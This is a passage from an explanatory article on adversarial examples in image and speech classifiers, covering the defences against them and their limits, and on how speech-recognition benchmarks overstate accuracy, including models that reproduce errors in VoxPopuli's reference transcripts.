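The effect is easiest to understand in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose that a high score $s$ means "cat", and that an attacker wants to raise the score but may change each input by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All the changes then push the score the same way:

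$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is therefore 1/255, which nobody can see. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, this change moves the score by

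$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

A common type of linear classifier turns the score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A picture with a score of −3 is given a 5% probability of being a cat. After the change, its score is 2.9 and the probability is 95%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, noise typically moves the score by $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 0.015, almost 400 times less than an adversarial change does. A classifier can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

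### The discovery and the first explanation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give an answer of their choice. They used the same kind of calculation as in training, but adjusted the picture instead of the network's weights. They made AlexNet label photographs of various objects as "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. They found such a change for every picture they tried.

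They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Accuracy was still 51% with noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but it fell to 0% with chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that the team had trained separately, even on different examples. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an adversarial example on one network and use it against another without knowing the second network's internals.

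At first, researchers suspected that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too irregular or had overfitted their training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that the cause was near-linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the calculation above should roughly apply to deep networks too. In a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens, a shift of this kind raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the shift was a quarter of the brightness range and therefore visible. The theory also led to a much faster attack, which treats a deep network as linear close to the original picture. This attack changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with an imperceptible shift.

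A linear calculation shows that many small changes are enough to fool a classifier, but it only approximates what happens in a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a normal picture and its altered copy lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network's output is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

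Speech recognisers have the same weakness. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes early work on hidden voice commands, which people hear as unintelligible noise but devices carry out. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner went further with targeted audio examples, where the attacker chooses the transcript in advance. The altered recording was 99% similar to the original.

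### Patterns that people cannot see

The linear calculation doesn't explain why training produces pixel weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that many of the faint patterns these weights detect do help predict the label.

Suppose that 10,000 pixels are on average one brightness step above a middle value in pictures of cats and one step below it in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 50 steps from picture to picture, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling them apart. But if the pixels vary independently, their average varies by only $50/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.5$ steps. A classifier that checks whether this average is above or below the middle value is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by two steps in the wrong direction reduces its accuracy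 to 2.3%.

Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful but non-robust feature. Let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of a pattern in picture $x$. The pattern is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

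For the average brightness of the 10,000 pixels, the first quantity is 1 step and the second is 1 − 2 = −1 step.

To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, the team altered each training picture very slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it. If the network now classified a picture of a dog as a cat, they labelled it "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal pictures with normal labels. They picked each new label at random in one version of the experiment, and in another they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label.

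| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would label every normal dog a cat. The tested network's correct answers must come from the faint patterns that the attack added.

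As with the chest tube, using these patterns raises a network's benchmark score. The tube stopped being a good cue when the patients changed, but a faint pattern may keep predicting the label in new photographs until somebody tampers with it, so even a fresh test set might not reveal the problem.

Researchers have since qualified this explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are linked to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are not just oddities of the dataset. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found attacks that do not use non-robust features.

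To distinguish attacks that use a real pattern in the data from those that exploit quirks of one network, the researchers trained four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, from different random starting points. An attack that uses a real pattern should affect all of them. When the researchers allowed a change of only 1/255 per value, about a third of the attacks succeeded. In 64% of these, the other networks' outputs changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, so the attacks mostly exploited quirks of one network. At 8/255, the usual size in CIFAR-10 tests, nearly all attacks succeeded and only 0.2% had so little effect on the other networks. When the researchers applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to pictures altered to fool just one network, that network gave the right answer again for about 86% of them. After ordinary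 attacks, the network still gave the wrong answer 95% of the time when the pictures were changed in these ways.

### Training against the worst case

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has already altered. The aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that give the smallest error under the most harmful allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

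Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The attack then starts again on the adjusted network.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack made adversarial training practical. On handwritten digits, this training cut the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly lowered the error on normal digits. Photographs are harder. Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it, often in ten small steps per picture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

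Adversarial training on photographs also tends to lower accuracy on normal pictures, and the example of the cats and dogs suggests why. Suppose the pictures also contain a visible cue, such as the shape of the ears, which is right 90% of the time and which a shift of two brightness steps can't change. With ordinary training, the network would use the faint pattern and be right at least 97.7% of the time. Adversarial training would teach it to ignore that pattern, which an attacker could alter to fool it, and to rely on the ears. Its accuracy would then be 90% with or without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data without this trade-off, for which one classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

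In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models on RobustBench with networks that had no adversarial training, to measure how much accuracy the models had lost. The last column of the table gives the average loss for models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same basic design. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

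| Benchmark | Largest change per value | Best robust accuracy | Same model on normal pictures | Average loss on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

The best CIFAR-10 model scores only slightly below the ordinary network on the leaderboard, which gets 94.8%, but it is much larger and had 300 million extra artificial pictures to learn from. The accuracy lost to adversarial training is therefore probably larger than this gap. The best networks without adversarial training reach 99.5%. Bunzel's comparison is also imperfect, because the ordinary scores come from published papers and software collections whose training methods differ.

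Progress on adversarial robustness has slowed. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among models listed on RobustBench rose from 44% for a network published in 2018 to 66% for one from October 2020, but the record from 2024 is less than eight points higher. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the record-holding CIFAR-10 model, doubt that larger networks and more data will solve the problem. From many training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Even getting close to that would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. On pictures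 of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 can therefore alter what people see, and a perfect score would require a network to give labels that people would reject.

The computation required is an even greater obstacle for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Training the record-holding CIFAR-10 model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took more than $10^{21}$ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training Llama-7B, a fairly small language model from 2023, took about 40 times as many, even without adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several papers that discuss whether it is practical to make such general-purpose models robust.

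### Why many published defences failed

Some published defences turned out to offer almost no protection. RobustBench lists four with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, though they get 89 to 94% of normal pictures right. Their weakness was missed at first because robust accuracy is much harder to measure than ordinary accuracy. A random sample of pictures gives a fair estimate of ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured by using an attack to search for mistakes, and a weak attack can miss them, so the measured figure can be too high but never too low.

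Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail, but a better attack can still find the network's mistakes. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed this on a defence from a leading computer-security conference. The network got 92% of normal pictures right. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, which should have raised suspicion because an attack is supposed to lower accuracy. He reversed the direction of the search by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

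RobustBench reduces this problem by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, but a fixed test can also miss mistakes. A defence called MeanSparse had 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it. Another defence fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. The best ImageNet model in the table also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.1% may be a little too high.

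For some networks, a mathematical proof can show that no allowed change to a picture alters the answer. One network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%, and the attacks lowered its accuracy to 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it gets only 44.7% of normal pictures right.

Carlini said in the talk that researchers had written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. A defence for an image classifier only has to keep the classifier giving the original label, and he said he could tell within two days whether one worked. He expects defences for language models to be harder to check, because nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's answer contains instructions for building a bomb.

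### What real attackers can change

The usual test for defences assumes an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this does not match real security problems. Attackers can often choose their own input, and their limits depend on their goals.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | The usual assumption in research on defences |
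| The content must stay the same | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| The input must not look or sound suspicious | A disguise at a face-recognition check |
| The input must serve a certain purpose | Malicious software that still has to run |
| No limit | A voice command when nobody is listening |

People who stream a boxing match illegally need to get past software that compares their video with the original. They crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen. The changes are obvious, but viewers accept them because they want to watch for free. A network that withstands changes of 8/255 per pixel value may still fail on a cropped picture.

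An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench gets 5.2% of normal pictures wrong. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 66% chance that it will misclassify at least one of 20 different pictures ($1 - 0.948^{20}$). The chance is 73% for the record-holding robust network and 94% for the 2018 network, which gets 12.9% of normal pictures wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on normal pictures. Limiting the number of attempts would do more to stop it.

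A command hidden in an advertisement might make a voice assistant unlock a door or order something. Hiding the command helps the attacker only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. If nobody is home, a plain spoken command would work just as well.

Classifiers can still be attacked. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and people who post intimate pictures to harass someone try to get past automated moderation. Someone who wants to pass an identity check as another person can use make-up or a mask. In these settings, accuracy on a random sample of normal inputs can greatly overstate how well a classifier will perform, because the opponent looks for inputs on which it fails. But the opponent rarely needs the change to be invisible. A harassing picture only has to show the victim recognisably, and a face-recognition system may never receive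 an image of the attacker's undisguised face, so the disguise doesn't have to resemble it.

It is also easier to defend against attackers who keep using the same trick, because the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. Those examples are a poor guide to future attacks if attackers can test each new model repeatedly and adapt to it. Gilmer and colleagues sketch their scenarios without figures on how often such attacks happen, so the scenarios show which defences would be relevant but not how large the threat is.

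Carlini agrees that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole, a well-known example, "is not a real threat". He studies such attacks partly to estimate the worst case, since a failure that a determined attacker can't cause won't happen by chance either. That reasoning holds only for the kinds of change the attacker was allowed to make. A classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail because of fog, an unfamiliar camera or any other natural shift in the data.

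Bunzel compares the accuracy lost to adversarial training with an insurance premium. Eight points of accuracy would be a lot for an app that sorts holiday photographs to lose, since hardly anyone has a reason to attack it. A company that checks video streams for pirated sport has determined opponents, but it would learn more from testing its software on cropped and refilmed matches than from measuring its robust accuracy at 8/255.

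## Speech recognisers and the speech that benchmarks leave out

Speech recognisers often fail even when no one is attacking them. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that current systems routinely get fewer than 5% of the words wrong on well-known test sets. When they ran seven widely used systems on ordinary English conversation, the average error rate was about 20%, and on children's English no system got below 18%.

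Image models mostly kept their rankings when tested on new pictures, but the rankings of speech recognisers change much more between the standard tests and everyday speech.

### Why error rates on standard tests are so low

Switchboard, on which Microsoft claimed human parity in 2016, at least contained spontaneous conversation. Several collections that became popular later are easier. LibriSpeech (2015) uses audiobooks, Common Voice and FLEURS use sentences that people read aloud, and VoxPopuli (2021) uses speeches from the European Parliament. People who read aloud rarely search for words, break off or talk over others, and they usually sit close to the microphone. FLEURS covers 102 languages but has less than three hours of test speech for each, so it can include few regional accents.

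Error rates also depend on text normalisation, a set of rules that removes unimportant differences between the system's output and the reference transcript before errors are counted. Without it, a recogniser that writes "color" would be marked wrong whenever the reference has "colour". The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, applies the same rules to every system. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), these rules remove punctuation and capital letters and change British spellings to American ones, among other things. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score does not show whether a system punctuates correctly, which someone dictating letters needs it to do.

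Developers once wrote separate rules for each benchmark to match the habits of its transcribers. Common rules have since replaced these, but Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that a large model can still match each benchmark's habits by learning them itself.

### The same error rate with different consequences

The word error rate (WER) counts every wrong word equally. If a doctor dictates "give her fifteen milligrams of morphine every four hours", two recognisers that each get one of the nine words wrong have the same WER, whichever words they miss.

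| | Transcript | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | give her fifteen milligrams of morphine **each** four hours | 11% |
| Recogniser B | give her **fifty** milligrams of morphine every four hours | 11% |

A nurse who follows the first transcript gives the right dose. One who follows the second gives more than three times as much.

Important words, such as people's names and drug names, are often harder to recognise than the rest, because they are rare in the training data and the surrounding words do little to narrow them down. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores specialist terms separately in recordings from twelve fields. On English medical terms, the best of 15 recognisers had an error rate of 12.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had 32.1%. On English terms from artificial intelligence, the lowest error rate was 22.5%.

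Codes are a harder case, because a single wrong character makes the whole code useless. If a recogniser gets each character right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets a ten-character code right only $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of the time. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests whether 19 systems recover such structured items exactly. Its 85 speakers dictated carefully in English from made-up workplace scenarios, so the results may not apply to a hurried call to a warehouse.

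### Changing one thing at a time

A high error rate on everyday recordings does not show what caused the errors. Tay and colleagues at the voice company Boson AI built a benchmark called WildASR to separate the causes. It covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and all of its speech comes from real people. The team counted wrong words in English and wrong characters in the other languages. The baseline was the seven systems' average error rate on undistorted sentences from FLEURS, which was 5.7% across the four languages.

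The team then applied one distortion at a time to these recordings, leaving the words unchanged. They added echo, simulated a microphone 4 to 16 metres away, passed the sound through two telephone formats, inserted short noises between stretches of speech, and cut off the loudest parts of the signal. They did the same with recordings of spontaneous conversation from another collection. The table gives the average English error rates.

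| Condition | Sentences read aloud | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline format | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile format | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Loudest parts cut off | 15.6% | 30.6% |

Switching from read speech to conversation raised the error rate more than any distortion of the read sentences did. Some of that increase may come from other differences between the two collections, such as the equipment or how people transcribed them.

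The averages also overstate how badly the typical system did with a distant microphone. Deepgram's Nova 2 went from 6.0% to 71.0% on the read English sentences, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went only from 3.6% to 6.5%. Without Nova 2, the average for the distant microphone would have been about 6.6% instead of 15.8%, so a buyer needs the figures for each system.

Even one system's average error can hide much higher error on some recordings. As Tay and colleagues made the echo stronger, the average error of Qwen2-Audio, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose gradually, but the error on the worst tenth of the recordings rose faster. They suggest finding the level of distortion at which the error on these worst cases starts to rise steeply, and setting the product not to transcribe speech distorted beyond that level.

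People who checked the WildASR recordings had an error rate of 4.7% averaged over all conditions, so most of the speech is intelligible. They may have found some conditions much harder than others.

### Conversations in fifteen Indian languages

For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) collected new speech instead of distorting old recordings. Pairs of people held unscripted telephone conversations on everyday topics, many of them on cheap smartphones with unstable connections. The benchmark has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people, and each of 139 regions contributes in proportion to its population.

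Normal scoring would have been unfair because many words in Indian languages, especially those borrowed from English, have several accepted spellings. The team used a language model to list the acceptable variants of each transcript and had people review the doubtful ones. A recogniser gets credit for any accepted variant and is not penalised for leaving out half-finished words. The table shows the error rates of four of the 14 systems in six of the languages.

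| System | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Malayalam | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 18.9% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| Indic Conformer | 8.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% | 26.0% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

The best systems handle unscripted calls well in Hindi and Bengali, but get about a fifth of the words wrong in Bhojpuri and a quarter in Maithili, even with lenient spelling rules. Average error rates by district, taken over four systems that support all 15 languages, ranged from about 4% to 44%. Rates could be much higher for people who had moved to another region, reaching 55 to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in the southern state of Tamil Nadu.

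A random caller's results would differ somewhat from these numbers because of how Bhogale and colleagues chose the recordings. They gave a word that occurred up to 100 times in the collection a hundred times the weight of a very common one, which probably made the test harder than ordinary speech. They also removed recordings with poor sound, which made it easier.

The way the team prepared the transcripts may have helped Indic Conformer, one of the systems in the test. People corrected drafts written by software, and for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili that software was Indic Conformer. It came within 1.6 percentage points of Sarvam Audio or slightly beat it in these four languages, but was at least 3.2 points behind in the other eleven. Indic Conformer may be better at those four languages, but it would also have scored better there if some of its wording survived the corrections.

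### How much of the order survives

Bhogale and colleagues compared six systems on their own test and on FLEURS, and found that systems with low error rates on FLEURS often did much worse on the calls. GigaSpeechBench allows a more exact comparison, because Tu and colleagues published scores for the same systems on it and on FLEURS in eight languages. The GigaSpeechBench recordings are mostly spontaneous talk from recent YouTube videos, with background noise and some overlapping voices, and professional annotators transcribed them.

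The rank correlation between these scores is 1 if the systems rank in the same order on both tests and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column leaves out GPT-4o Transcribe, which did far worse on GigaSpeechBench than expected from its FLEURS scores.

| Language | Best system on FLEURS | Its error, FLEURS → GigaSpeechBench | Its rank on GigaSpeechBench | Rank correlation | Without GPT-4o Transcribe |
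|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | GPT-4o Transcribe | 5.9% → 48.8% | 11 of 11 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.4% → 30.0% | 3 of 12 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Korean | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 3.8% → 11.8% | 1 of 11 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Meta OmniASR | 7.8% → 52.4% | 6 of 12 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Indonesian | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.9% → 22.9% | 4 of 11 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.7% → 10.5% | 2 of 11 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
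| Filipino | Google Chirp 3 | 6.6% → 28.2% | 3 of 11 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Malay | Google Chirp 3 | 3.9% → 29.0% | 1 of 11 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

In six of the eight languages, the system that scored best on FLEURS was among the four best on everyday speech, but in Thai it was the worst. FLEURS scores therefore help somewhat in choosing a system, but they are a much weaker guide than old ImageNet scores were to the order of networks on the rebuilt test set.

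For some languages, a test in another language is a better guide to how systems rank than a test in the same language, provided its recordings are of the right kind. Among the eleven systems with scores in both Thai and Vietnamese, the Thai ranking on GigaSpeechBench has a correlation of 0.72 with the Vietnamese ranking on the same benchmark, but only 0.04 with the Thai ranking on FLEURS. Korean and Japanese show the same pattern. Indonesian and Malay do not, since each language's FLEURS ranking predicts its GigaSpeechBench ranking at least as well as the other language's GigaSpeechBench ranking does.

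The comparison with images is not entirely fair to speech recognisers. The rebuilt ImageNet set was collected in the same way as the original, whereas GigaSpeechBench contains a different kind of speech from FLEURS. Nearly all the image networks had also learned from the same training pictures, while speech companies train on different and mostly secret collections. And when a dozen good systems have similar FLEURS scores, small changes are enough to reorder them. But a company choosing a recogniser is in the same situation, because it has to pick from a handful of good systems to transcribe customers who aren't reading aloud.

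One should be more careful with the winners on GigaSpeechBench itself, because several members of the team work at Alibaba, whose FunASR and Qwen systems came first in 11 of the 14 languages and regional varieties of Arabic. This is a reason to wait for others to repeat the test, though it doesn't show that the test is biased. It affects the rank correlations less, because the comparison includes no published FLEURS scores for the two Alibaba systems that came first.

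### Accents, children and older people

In 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues found in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* that recognisers from large American companies made many more errors on Black speakers than on white speakers. The result made a single average harder to defend, since a system could meet its overall target and still serve some customers badly. The three 2026 benchmarks show that other gaps are still large, but none of them compares Black and white Americans, so they do not show whether that gap has closed.

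However, the size of a gap depends heavily on the recordings. WildASR and GigaSpeechBench both tested Whisper Large v3 and GPT-4o Transcribe on similar groups of English speakers.

| English speakers | Whisper, WildASR | Whisper, GigaSpeechBench | GPT-4o Transcribe, WildASR | GPT-4o Transcribe, GigaSpeechBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With various accents | 4.1% | 7.9% to 27.2% | 2.6% | 17.1% to 66.1% |
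| Children | 21.7% | 21.2% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| Older adults | 0.2% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 36.9% |

WildASR and GigaSpeechBench roughly agree on children's speech but differ on older adults'. On WildASR, recognition of older adults' English is nearly perfect, while on GigaSpeechBench Whisper gets one word in six wrong. WildASR took its recordings of older (50 and over) and accented English speakers from a collection for training speech synthesisers, which needs clean recordings, whereas GigaSpeechBench used spontaneous speech. An accent alone may therefore cause less trouble than an accent in a noisy conversation.

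WildASR also shows that a system can recognise one group's speech well and another's badly. ElevenLabs Scribe V1 and GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rates on accented English and the highest on children's English. Qwen2-Audio was the worst of the seven systems on accented English but the best on regional accents of Mandarin, with an error rate of 7.5% compared with 37.9% for the next best.

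In Voice of India, recognisers' accuracy varied little with income. They did slightly worse on men than on women, and worse on people aged 18 to 22 than on those over 46. Region made a much bigger difference than income, gender or age, so a developer who checked only age and gender would have missed the people whose speech was recognised worst.

Developers who lack recordings of a group may make artificial ones, but these can be easier to recognise than real speech. Tay and colleagues tested Whisper on children's speech and on the same words read by a speech synthesiser in a child's voice. Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on the real speech and 3.7% on the artificial speech. The synthesiser reproduced the high pitch of children's voices but not their hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

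### What varied web audio did for Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 as an attempt at a recogniser that would work on many kinds of speech without further training for each. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio, with transcripts of uneven quality, rather than a small, carefully prepared collection. This approach resembles training image models on varied pictures, which helped some of them on new photographs.

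Later tests partly support the approach. Whisper Large v3 made fewer errors than the newer Scribe v2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-4o Transcribe on all six English accents in GigaSpeechBench. But its error rates on Algerian Arabic (72.0%) and Moroccan Arabic (91.9%) were among the highest of any system tested. A large collection from the web can still contain little speech of a particular kind.

### Recognisers that copy a benchmark's mistakes

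A recogniser can lower its error rate on a public test by adapting to the test, without getting better at transcribing speech. This is hard to detect from the error rate, because better transcription lowers it too. In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at the voice company Hume AI tested 11 open models for this adaptation. They looked for places where the sound does not support the reference transcript, because a recogniser that relies on the sound should not match the reference there.

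VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, speakers often open with "thank you, Mr President", and the reference omits the thanks. Researchers looked for words on which four accurate recognisers all contradicted the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 probable errors, affecting 40% of the recordings and about 3% of the words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of these. When testing one of the four recognisers, the researchers used the other three to identify errors.

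The six models with the lowest VoxPopuli error rates, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18 to 30% of the mistakes. Every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10% of them.

| Model | Full recording | Only the words around the mistake | Full recording plus 8 seconds of ordinary conversation | New recordings from Parliament, with their own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
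| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The copying could account for much of the leaders' advantage. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that copies 30% of those errors instead of 2% gains about $0.03 \times (0.30 - 0.02) = 0.8$ percentage points. The six leaders are ahead of the other models by at least 0.7 points. Networks trained on ImageNet gained similarly by reproducing its wrong labels.

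The middle columns show that the leading models can often transcribe the disputed words correctly. Cohere's model never transcribed the opening thanks when it received the full recording, but did so 94% of the time when it received only the opening. For five of the six leading models, adding unrelated conversation to the end of the recording removed most of the copying, while adding another VoxPopuli recording left it in place. The sound of the whole recording, such as the voice and the room, seems to make these models transcribe the way the benchmark does.

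In a second test, the team silenced a spoken number and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. A lucky guess from the rest of the sentence proves nothing, so they measured how much the remaining sound raised the probability of the right number $r$:

$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\ln p(r \mid x) - \ln p(r \mid x_\emptyset)}{|r|}$$

Here $x$ is the recording with the number silenced, $x_\emptyset$ is a completely silent recording of the same length, and $|r|$ is the number of characters in the number. For Cohere's model, $\lambda$ averaged 1.52 on real VoxPopuli recordings, which makes the right answer for a five-letter number about $e^{5 \times 1.52} \approx 2{,}000$ times as probable as with silence. When a synthetic voice unrelated to the benchmark read the same sentences, $\lambda$ fell to 0.54, which makes the answer only about 15 times as probable. The rest of the sentence can legitimately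 help a model narrow down the number, but the words were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the fall. Whisper's $\lambda$ rose from 0.70 to 1.01 with the synthetic voice, which suggests that poor synthetic speech does not explain it either.

The third test used different spellings that sound the same, such as "Mr" in VoxPopuli's transcripts and "Mister" in LibriSpeech's. A model's score is the lower of its share of "Mr" on VoxPopuli and its share of "Mister" on LibriSpeech. A model that always writes the same form gets 0, and one that chooses at random gets no more than about 0.5. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 0.5, so they must have used the sound to tell the two collections apart. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of these tests, reports that the sets of models caught by each test only partly overlapped.

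The behaviour is more specific to the test recordings in some models than in others. Lebryk and colleagues followed VoxPopuli's original procedure to collect parliamentary speeches from June 2026, too recent for any of the models to have trained on. Cohere's model copied far fewer mistakes on these speeches, but Phi-4 copied as many as before. Phi-4 may have learned how parliamentary transcripts usually differ from the spoken words, and not only in this test set. The new speeches are the closest counterpart in speech to the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the team used them to study copying and did not publish a ranking of the recognisers.

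It is also unclear how the models came to copy mistakes. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in its training set, but the leading models copied no more mistakes from those speakers than from the others. Most of the models that copied the most mistakes had trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, so benchmark recordings may have more influence in a smaller training set. Developers could also cause the copying by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark.

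A new benchmark made by distorting old recordings can have the same problem. Cohere's model copied about as many VoxPopuli mistakes when the team added noise or echo as it did on the original recordings. WildASR's read sentences come from the public FLEURS test set, so they carry a similar risk, although nobody has reported this kind of copying on FLEURS.

Hugging Face added about 30 hours of private test speech to the Open ASR Leaderboard in May 2026. It gives no separate score for each collection of private recordings, which makes it harder to tune a system to one of them. The default ranking still uses only the public tests. Two companies that sell speech data to developers supplied the private recordings. Hugging Face has asked them not to give this test data to clients, but a developer who buys similar recordings from them could still gain an advantage.

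### Text that nobody spoke

Most recognisers write a transcript one word or part of a word at a time. They choose each word $w_t$ according to the sound $x$ and the words they have already written:

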